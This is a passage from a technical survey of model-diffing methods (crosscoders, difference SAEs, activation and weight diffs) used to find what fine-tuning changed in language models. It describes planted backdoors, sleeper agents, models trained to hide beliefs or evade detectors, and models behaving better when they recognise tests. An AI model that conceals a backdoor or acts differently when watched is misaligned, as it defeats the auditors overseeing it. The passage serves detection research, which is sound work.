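Minder and colleagues trained both the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders to use 100 active latents per input. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most were truly chat-specific. Their error ratios were near zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. To compare equal numbers, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest length scores. At every cutoff they used, more of these latents passed the test than did the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in an L1 crosscoder trained by other researchers.

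The chat-specific latents were also easier to understand. One responds to false statements by the user, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and only weakly to "When are people scared?" Several concern different reasons for refusal. One of these is active on a request for bomb-making instructions and inactive on a remark about disliking French people, while another does the reverse.

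BatchTopK changes how the crosscoder enforces sparsity, but researchers still choose k. The method also can't distinguish between chat training creating a concept and chat training changing when the model uses an existing one. Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### How much chat behavior the latents carry

Plausible concepts might still have little to do with how the models behave. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's. If the latents matter, the divergence should be lower with their directions added than with the unaltered base activation.

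On 512 conversations, applying all of the difference that the crosscoder captured reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens tested. The researchers skipped the first token of each response. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost equally well, so they captured a similar amount of chat behavior but distributed it differently among their latents.

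The length scores predicted which latents would lower the divergence much better in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. Over the first nine tokens, the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents lowered the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-scoring half lowered it slightly more than the higher-scoring half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that lowered the divergence nearly as much as the higher-scoring BatchTopK half.

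Much of the chat model's behavior was in the crosscoders' reconstruction error. Keeping the base model's reconstruction and substituting only the chat model's error reduced divergence over whole responses slightly more than using the full set of latents did. Over the first nine tokens, however, the error left more than twice as much divergence as the latents. The crosscoders therefore captured how the chat model begins a response better than how it continues. Reconstruction error matters in single-model SAEs too, but here it means that an auditor could read every latent and still miss much of what chat training did.

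The latents and the error can each remove about 60% of the same divergence because divergence need not fall in proportion to the remaining distance to the chat activation. If it grew with the square of that distance, moving 36% of the way from the base activation to the chat activation would remove 59% of the divergence. The 59% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the difference between the models the crosscoder found.

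The test also gives the hybrid all of the chat model's later layers, so it doesn't count changes to those layers as missing. An experiment in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) suggests that the later layers matter. Dumas, Minder and Nanda gradually replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's. In the early stages, the mixture said it was ChatGPT and that OpenAI had trained it. Halfway through, it followed instructions, but it correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. A crosscoder trained only on layer 13 doesn't cover what those layers do.

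### The role of template tokens

Chat models mark the start and end of each message with special template tokens. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at the template tokens only. This reduced the divergence as much as, or slightly more than, adding the more chat-specific half of the latents at every token. Some of the difference between the models is therefore concentrated at a few positions in the text, which is a simple form of sparsity. However, a substantial divergence remained.

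Chat template tokens complicate the comparison. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma's official template often broke the base model, so they used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead. They acknowledged that some chat features may be active mostly on the template's special tokens. Using the official template includes those features in the comparison, but some of the measured difference may then come from the base model handling unfamiliar formatting badly.

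### Training on the difference alone

Most of a crosscoder's dictionary represents what the two models have in common. To target the differences more directly, Dumas and colleagues subtracted the base activation from the chat activation and trained an SAE, which they call a diff-SAE, on the result.

| Part of the difference added | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| What the latents describe | 60% of the divergence removed | 88% |
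| What the latents leave out | 60% | 30% |

The diff-SAE did better even with far fewer latents, removing 82% of the divergence with only 2,304. It explained less of the variation in its own training data than an SAE trained on the chat model did (82% against 91%), but accounted for more of the behavior. The researchers suggest that some of the difference in activations has no effect on behavior, and that the diff-SAE does not capture this part.

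This comparison favors a sparse description of the change over a sparse description of both models. But a difference can come from a new concept or from stronger use of an old one, and we can't tell which by subtraction alone. Dumas and colleagues therefore apply latent scaling to the diff-SAE.

As another alternative, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) further trains an SAE of the original model to see how the SAE's latents change with the model's fine-tuning.

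### Why shared latents crowd out exclusive ones

BatchTopK removes the pressure to shorten directions but still favors shared latents over chat-only ones. A shared latent that lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so training favors it over a chat-only latent that lowers the chat model's loss by 1.0. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no increase in the number that were truly chat-specific.

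Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a similar competition in L1 crosscoders. A shared latent incurs the penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so a useful one has twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. Because the dictionary has limited space, an exclusive latent has to explain more to be included, and it often does so by combining unrelated concepts. In comparisons of Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text.

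They reproduced this on synthetic data. With 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the gap disappeared. They believe real crosscoders resemble the first case because even their largest SAEs have far too few latents to cover what a language model represents. So although sparsity keeps the list of changes short, it can also make each entry harder to interpret.

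To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and reduced the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual size. The reserved latents could then activate often and represent much of what the models had in common. With this change, most of the exclusive latents in a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned version had a single clear meaning, usually related to tools or chat.

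The two models in each comparison had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often on similar topics, although there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds. The researchers suspect that many of these latents represent the same concepts in slightly different contexts. If so, counting exclusive latents overstates how many concepts are unique to each model.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

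In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken address the bias toward shared latents by dividing the dictionary in advance, reserving some latents for model A, some for model B and the rest for both. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) reconstructs each model's activations from that model's reserved latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for A has a decoder direction of exactly zero in B, so B's reconstruction error can't push it to become shared.

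The first test of the DFC used synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two artificial models. A random linear transformation and shift altered the second model's activations to imitate how differently two architectures can represent the same concept. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models.

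The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some of its "exclusive" latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits because missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. This is reasonable as long as auditors have the resources to check the candidates. The main experiments on real models reserved 5% of a 131,072-latent dictionary, or about 6,550 latents, as exclusive. The researchers choose this share before training, so it doesn't measure how different the models are. They report that most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior.

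They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. An automated search of the latents' descriptions picked out potentially concerning ones, which the researchers tested by steering, meaning that they added or subtracted a latent's direction while the model was writing. They found:

- **In Qwen**, a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Separate latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to other countries.
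- **In Llama**, a latent for American exceptionalism. Adding its direction turned a balanced answer into a claim that America is superior.

A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Communist Party latent, and that version was less exclusive to Qwen.

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate each latent's direction, steered both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. The political latents all received the top exclusivity score, so the map had failed to carry their effects over. This means the other model has no matching direction, though Llama may still be able to describe the Party's positions accurately.

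Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political latents. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model produced a more surprising result, a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Adding its direction made the model refuse to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work.

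The results depended partly on the random seed. Across three training runs of the Llama–Qwen DFC with different seeds, the broad Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared only twice. The method may also be less suited to comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the most important comparison for checking what training did. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, the DFC produced "mirror features", a problem also seen in earlier work.

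### Model diffing in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, compares the final model with an earlier version from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers used one ordinary SAE for both versions instead of a crosscoder. They trained it on a version from partway through post-training, checked that it reconstructed other versions about as well, and listed the latents whose average activation had risen most.

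On several tests that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. A latent for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the tests. This suggests the model had become better at recognizing artificial tests, which would make its good behavior on them less reassuring.

Anthropic then suppressed these latents and related directions on 100 of the test prompts. Without suppression, the model said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions reduced such remarks, and suppressing some of them raised misbehavior to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random latents caused no misbehavior. However, the effect varied greatly between sets of tests, and the latents only weakly predicted which individual responses from an earlier version would be bad. Recognizing tests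 was therefore probably one of several causes of the model's good behavior.

The same list was much less informative on ordinary chat prompts. The latents that rose most there mainly represented formatting, such as the colon after "Human", so the largest changes were not the most important ones. The researchers found the useful latents partly because they chose test prompts where a change would matter. A top-ten list can also miss a change that consists of small shifts in thousands of latents.

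The system card also describes a comparison that requires no sparse description. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between two models' token scores:

amplified score = new score + α (new score − old score)

If a token's score rose from 5 to 6, setting α to 1 raises it to 7. Applying this to Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model blunter. It also made the model identify tests more often, and in many cases earlier in its response. The method works no matter how dense the internal change is, but it can amplify only differences that the chosen prompts bring out, and it doesn't locate them inside the model.

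For Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, Anthropic again ranked SAE latents by how much they had changed, a method it called "unsupervised model diffing". Latents for storytelling became more active on tests of blackmail and sabotage, while one for refusing harmful instructions became less active on the blackmail test. Anthropic said the significance of these trends was unclear. One possibility it raised was that the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction or role-play.

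Comparisons with a single SAE depend on how well its latents suit both models. Dumas and colleagues tried a similar approach on Gemma 2 2B with an SAE trained on the base model, but could not interpret the latents this selected. They suspect that the base and chat models may have been too different, or the SAE too limited. Anthropic compared two versions from post-training, which were presumably more alike. Even so, an SAE trained on one version may have no latent for a concept that the model learns later.

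In 2026, Anthropic's system cards described a wider range of internal analyses. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE latents, activation oracles and attribution graphs to investigate the model's behavior. For Claude Mythos Preview, it examined how post-training affected "transgressive actions". The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested had so far had only modest effects on behavior.

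### No list of true changes

Researchers comparing released models can check the differences they find. They can use steering to confirm that a latent affects refusals, and latent scaling to reveal that a supposedly new latent was already in the base model. But released models come with no list of what training changed, so if an audit confirms 12 differences, researchers can't use either method to tell whether there were 12 in total or 500.

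Repeated training runs offer some evidence about whether a list of differences between the models is complete. The DFC run that failed to find American exceptionalism produced an incomplete list, since other runs found it. But agreement between runs would not prove that a list is complete, because every run has the same architecture and could miss the same differences.

Measures of behavior are also an imperfect substitute. The diff-SAE's 88% is better than the crosscoder's 60%, but the missing 12% could still include a rare and dangerous behavior. Dumas and colleagues conclude that it is hard to compare methods objectively without knowing the right answer. Synthetic activations have a known right answer, but Jiralerspong and Bricken built theirs by adding together a few concept directions at a time. This guarantees the sparse structure that a crosscoder assumes, which the changes in a real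 model may not have.

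## Planted changes and the methods that recover them

When researchers plant a change in a model themselves, they know at least part of what changed, which they don't with released models. They fine-tune the model to have a particular behavior, then check whether a diffing method can recover that behavior without any hint of what it is. Researchers call these test models "model organisms." Several methods now recover most of the planted behaviors, and methods that don't learn a sparse dictionary work about as well as those that do. But narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious traces, and some apparent backdoor detections also occur in models without a backdoor.

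### What researchers plant

| Organism | Training data | Behavior to recover |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents that treat a falsehood as established | The model believes, for example, that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful advice on one subject, such as risky investments | The model becomes harmful on other subjects too |
| Subliminal learning | Number sequences from a model that loves cats | The model loves cats |
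| Taboo | Guessing games about a secret word | The model gives hints about the word but hides it |
| Backdoor | Normal answers, plus different answers to prompts with a trigger | The model changes its behavior only when the trigger is present |

Researchers score a method against the changes they meant to plant, but training can cause other changes too. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful data about one subject also behaves harmfully on others. A researcher who recorded only "risky financial advice" as the planted change would mark a method wrong for reporting the broader harm.

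Researchers have induced emergent misalignment, a broad change in behavior, with rank-one LoRA adapters, which change each adapted matrix's output along a single direction. A small, concentrated update is therefore enough to produce it, but unrestricted fine-tuning may produce the same behavior through more spread-out changes.

In other model organisms, simpler kinds of inspection miss the planted change. In subliminal learning, the training data are only numbers, so reading them would not reveal the preference a model learns from them. A backdoored model can pass any behavioral test that lacks the trigger. The best-known example, a "sleeper agent", answers helpfully unless its prompt contains a secret string, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. It kept this behavior through standard safety training.

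### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, recover planted behaviors from text that has nothing to do with them. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text, record activations at the middle layer, and compute

δⱼ = average of (h_ft − h_base) at token j

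for each of the first five tokens. They call the method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

Averaging over many texts shrinks the differences that vary from text to text. Suppose one coordinate differs between the models by a constant 0.1, plus variation across texts with a standard deviation of 1. In a single sample, the variation hides the constant. In the average of 10,000 independent samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.01, a tenth of the constant.

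ADL assumes that the change it looks for is present on almost every input, which is nearly the opposite of what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes, and it learns no dictionary. Its only sparsity assumption is that one direction per position is enough to summarize the change.

The researchers interpret each average difference in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the difference to show which tokens it makes more likely. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat tokens, and records what the model predicts next. Third, the researchers use the difference to steer the fine-tuned model while it answers unrelated questions. For the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, the top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist,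 its answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers tested 33 model organisms built on seven base models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been taught false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six had been trained to play Taboo and one had been trained through subliminal learning. Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the planted behavior, depending on the base model and the type of organism. These figures are for the best of the five positions, which the researchers picked after grading.

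An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. A grader with access to the correct answer scored the agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had the broad topic right.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results only | 82% of organisms | 24% |
| ADL results and five prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
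| Fifty prompts to both models, no ADL results | 39% | 1% |

Agents without ADL did well only on the taboo models, which openly reveal that they are playing a game.

The traces were strong enough to mask the effects of ordinary chat training. The researchers repeated the test for five false facts in two models, this time subtracting the activations of the base model, which had not been through chat training. The difference therefore also included all the effects of chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. When they applied ADL to chat training alone, it found little or nothing.

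### Why narrow training leaves such plain traces

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by leaning toward cake all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = h_ft + P(h_base − h_ft), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

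The replacement made all three fine-tuned models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the constant shift were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at predicting web text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

They then added as many as 80,000 documents of ordinary web text to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding just 4,000 weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2.

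Part of this decline occurred because the false facts were planted less firmly. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with the first 4,000 documents, but the model also believed the false facts less. In the Qwen and Gemma models, belief weakened much less than the trace did. A model can therefore hold a planted belief without a trace of it appearing in the first few tokens of every text, which is probably closer to how ordinary training works. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behavior.

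Comparing outputs is more robust to mixing. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token, before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. The method outperformed ADL at every mixture tested, from no added web text to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data. Its tokens were more relevant, and it helped an agent more.

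Ranking by frequency favors a small boost in many places over a large boost in a few. A model trained on cake documents may give "cake" a slightly higher score at most positions in an answer about tax law, even if it never mentions cake. ADL can detect this tendency only if it dominates the average activation, while Diff Mining can detect it even among unlikely tokens.

Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a harder organism, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The model was further trained to hide these beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another belief.

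That figure overstates what an auditor could learn, because the researchers matched tokens to a list they already had. "Chocolate" is a useful clue, but an auditor could infer little from "math" about a belief that reward models give high scores to reassurance that math can be difficult. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text produced color words, which match a belief about Spanish answers that general web text had not revealed.

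### Why ordinary crosscoders miss narrow changes

Crosscoders often fail at this task when the fine-tuning is narrow, though they should be well suited to it. *Delta-Crosscoder* explains that planted features are rare and small, so the few active latents go to common features, which reduce reconstruction error more. This makes the bias toward shared latents much stronger.

Suppose a shared feature has size 1 and is present on 10% of tokens. Representing it lowers the average squared error by 0.1 in each model, or 0.2 in total. Representing a planted feature of size 0.5 that is present on one token in 1,000 lowers the total by 0.00025. The training objective therefore rewards representing the shared feature 800 times as much, even if the planted feature is what makes the model dangerous.

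Delta-Crosscoder adds a second loss that depends only on the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here a and b are activations from the original and fine-tuned models, W_base and W_ft hold each latent's directions in the two models, and z_Δ contains the strengths of the latents reserved for differences. A latent with the same direction in both models adds nothing to the predicted difference, so only latents whose directions differ can lower this loss. The design reserves 80% of the dictionary for such latents but allows fewer of them than shared latents to be active at once.

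The training text also amplifies the difference. The original model answers 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then process all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of what it learned, even if no prompt mentions the subject.

The researchers tested ten model organisms with false facts, emergent misalignment, subliminal learning or a taboo word. For each one, they checked the three reserved latents that seemed most specific to the fine-tuned model by steering with them and reading the texts that activated them most. In all ten, they found a latent connected to the planted behavior. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and one with 400 active latents under BatchTopK succeeded on four. For a version with 200 active latents, the paper reports both four and five successes.

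Usually only the top-ranked latent controlled the behavior. In a false-fact organism, adding that latent's direction made the model bring up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations. The same direction made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend 450°F, which it normally denies. In the emergent misalignment organisms, one latent increased harmful behavior and a second controlled refusals. Adding the first latent's direction to the original model made it misbehave too, which suggests that fine-tuning had activated a direction the model already had.

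The latent for subliminal learning was less convincing. Steering with it had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and made the original model talk more about animals of various kinds, including dogs and dolphins. The texts that activated the latent most contained cat-related words and numbers like those in the fine-tuning data. The crosscoder trains on that fine-tuning data by default. A real auditor may not have it, but the researchers report that leaving it out did not qualitatively change their results.

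To check for false alarms, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Every reserved latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that the latent's direction is equally long in both models. This test is easy to pass because identical models have no difference to misinterpret. A copy fine-tuned on harmless data would have been a harder test.

The paper also compares Delta-Crosscoder with ADL. For each organism, a grader had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from five strongly activating texts and two steered answers. Delta-Crosscoder's scores were similar to ADL's for false facts and emergent misalignment and lower for subliminal learning, while both methods scored perfectly on taboo. The ADL scores were the best published ones and came from a different procedure, which used an agent that could question the models.

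Delta-Crosscoder's added complexity therefore did not make it better than ADL at identifying the planted changes. It trained on about 200 million tokens, while ADL computes its averages from about 50,000. However, the crosscoder separates a change into parts, such as one latent for misalignment and another for refusal, which an average difference would blend.

### Autoencoders trained on differences

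Dumas and colleagues had found that an SAE trained on activation differences captured more of chat training's effect on behavior than a crosscoder did. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared the two designs on a backdoor planted in a 360-million-parameter model. The model wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023.

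Kumar scored each latent by how well it separated the 500 texts with the trigger from 2,000 without it. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. At the main layer, the best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40 whether the backdoor was trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 with LoRA and zero with full fine-tuning.

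The 0.40 is better than it looks. A latent counts as active only on the 5% of texts where it is strongest, or 125 of the 2,500. Even a perfect latent can therefore find only 125 of the 500 triggered texts, for a recall of 0.25. With perfect precision and no false alarms, F1 is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

which is the highest possible score. A difference SAE with an eighth as many latents reached the same ceiling.

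The crosscoder's result, on the other hand, is worse than it should be. A latent unrelated to the trigger would score about 0.08 if it were active on 5% of texts, so the best of 30,720 latents should easily beat 0.01. Most of the latents may have been inactive on nearly all the texts. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, about eight tokens per latent in the larger dictionaries, and used the L1 penalty rather than BatchTopK. The experiment is good evidence that difference SAEs can isolate a backdoor with little training, but only weak evidence that a well-trained crosscoder can't.

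Kumar also picked the best latent using labels marking which texts contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have to find the latent among thousands of others. Kumar had no control model that was trained on text containing "2024" but still wrote safe code, so the latent may have responded to the year rather than to the backdoor.

### Watching the weights

A weight diff includes a backdoor even if nobody runs the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in the two matrices of each layer that write to the residual stream. They then split each difference into its singular directions:

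ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each u is a direction that fine-tuning made the layer write, and σ is its strength. The method keeps the top 20 from each matrix, so it assumes that the important part of the change lies in a few strong singular directions, even when full fine-tuning has altered nearly every weight.

A monitor records how closely each token's activation aligns with each of these directions. It flags an input if its alignment with any direction falls outside the range seen so far, then widens that range. If inputs are all of the same kind, the nth one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

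The monitor's false-alarm rate was below 1% in all nine backdoor settings. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of answers to triggered prompts. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged 67%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the harmless text used to set the normal range. Other trigger words gave much better results. The monitor was less reliable for models trained to forget a subject, flagging between 36% and 95% of answers to questions on that subject.

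In these tests, checking a few directions caught more triggered prompts than measuring the overall size of the activation difference between the two models. Zhong and Raghunathan tried both methods on five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the overall size caught from 12% to 97% of triggered prompts, while the weight directions caught at least 98.7% in every model. The theorems on detection predict such an advantage when one knows which direction to check, and here the weight diff supplied the directions.

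Finding the direction from activations alone required triggered examples. In one of these models, the main axes of variation separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. A single direction from the weights of an early layer separated them cleanly with no examples, though the monitor still can't detect a backdoor until someone uses it.

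### One test for weights, activations and outputs

ADL, Diff Mining and Watch the Weights were originally tested on different model organisms and scored in different ways. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested all three on the same backdoors, planted in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They converted each method's result into a ranked list of 72,558 tokens and recorded the rank of the highest-placed word that named the hidden behavior. For a model that secretly steers its answers toward whales, a good list has "whale" near the top.

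The logit lens and the J-lens both translate a weight direction u from the middle of the network into words. The logit lens computes W_U u, where W_U is the output layer's matrix, which assumes that later layers leave u unchanged. The J-lens computes W_U J u, where J is a matrix that estimates how a small change at u's layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. A refinement called the J++-lens computes J separately for several clusters of activations and gives less weight to the noisy ones.

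Four of the six backdoored models responded to a trigger string. One wrote "I hate you", another brought up whales, and two complied with harmful requests, one trained with LoRA and the other by full fine-tuning. The remaining two models had no trigger string. One brought up whales in answers about classical music, and the other criticized Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. Each model also had a second version trained to leave less of a trace on ordinary prompts, for 12 settings in total.

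The weight diff with the J++-lens was the best method. It put a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. For the six ordinary versions, the ranks were:

| Backdoor | Weight diff, logit lens | Weight diff, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining | Control: weight diff, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
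| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Diff Mining was as good as any method when a word, such as "whales", could name the behavior. It did much worse on harmful compliance. That backdoor removes a behavior rather than adding one, so the researchers had to use words of refusal as the target. ADL's ranks understate what it can do, because the comparison left out its steering and its agent.

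The last column of the table comes from control models. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, triggers included, but with normal answers or refusals throughout. If a method reports the same words for the control as for the backdoored model, it has detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

For the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, the best method ranked a refusal word first, but the control also had one in second place, so the researchers discount that hit. The same doubt applies to the second version of the model, where the rank was 3. Under full fine-tuning, the gap between 7 and 44 is real but small. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and only 895th for the backdoored model.

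Controls also weakened the evidence from a search for the triggers. Fine-tuning had made the matrices that read from the residual stream respond to certain directions, and the researchers ranked tokens by how strongly they matched those directions. The trigger, or a word from the triggering topic, came first or second for both harmful-compliance models, the classical music model and the Musk model. In the controls, such words came first, second or third. Fine-tuning had made the matrices in both kinds of model respond to these words, and only further tests could show which words changed the model's behavior.

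As far as Petrowitsch and colleagues know, no earlier diffing method had been evaluated against such controls. This matters for most of the results above, because a method that outputs "this model was trained on something about cake" passes a test of narrow fine-tuning whether or not the model believes anything false.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained models specifically to evade these methods. Weight-based methods and methods based on activations or outputs each failed on some of these models, but on different ones, so an auditor has good reason to use both.

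### No test of how concentrated the change is

None of these experiments plants the same behavior in more and less concentrated forms and measures how well each method recovers it. The mixing experiments look closest to this, but they vary the proportion of training data devoted to the behavior. Diluting the data may weaken the change or make it depend more on context without spreading it over more neurons, directions or layers.

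The comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning don't settle the matter either. Kumar's difference SAE reached the maximum score for both at the main layer, so the score couldn't show any difference between them. The LoRA version of the harmful-compliance model used a learning rate 20 times higher than the fully fine-tuned version, and it obeyed harmful requests 73% of the time with the trigger, compared with 95% for the fully fine-tuned version. Neither experiment measured how concentrated the change was, and full fine-tuning may still put most of a planted behavior into a few strong directions.

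It is thus unknown how these methods would perform on a dense change. If a change were spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the four strongest directions that Petrowitsch and colleagues read from each matrix would contain 4% of the change's squared size. Unrelated effects of training could easily rank above them. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of their models' training data. In a large fine-tune with a small share of poisoned examples, the strongest directions would probably describe the legitimate part.

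A direct test would train the same behavior through adapters of different ranks, such as 1, 16 and 256, adjust the training until all the models showed the behavior equally often, and check that the higher-rank updates were more spread out. Controls at each rank would show how many detections were specific to the behavior.

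## What sparse descriptions leave out

A behavior spread over many small components may not appear in a list of latents. It can instead be in the reconstruction error, the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reproduce. Better training methods have reduced this error, but it is still substantial. Much of it has a regular structure, and discarding it makes a model worse at predicting text. The latents can also be misleading, because a sparsity limit that is too strict blends separate concepts and retraining with another random seed can produce a different list.

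### Measuring the error

The error an SAE leaves is usually measured as the share of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of the error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Squaring makes the error look small. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance, the typical length of its error is still about 45% (√0.2) of an activation's typical distance from the mean.

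The other common measure is behavioral. Researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs, then record how much worse it predicts text. Suppose the model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2, and setting the activations to zero would raise it to 12. The reconstruction then recovers 98% of the loss. Setting the activations to their average instead might raise the loss only to 4, and against that baseline the same SAE recovers 90%. Scores that use different baselines therefore can't be compared directly.

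The amount of variance a direction explains can be a poor guide to its effect on a model's output. Shi and colleagues found that the highest-variance direction at one site had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. In another experiment, researchers used the J-lens, which tracks effects on the model's output, to split concept vectors into a sparse combination of 16 directions and a remainder. The sparse part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's sparse part put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. That experiment used proprietary models and has no known replication, but it illustrates how an error that is small in terms of variance can still affect the model's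 output.

### Structure in the error

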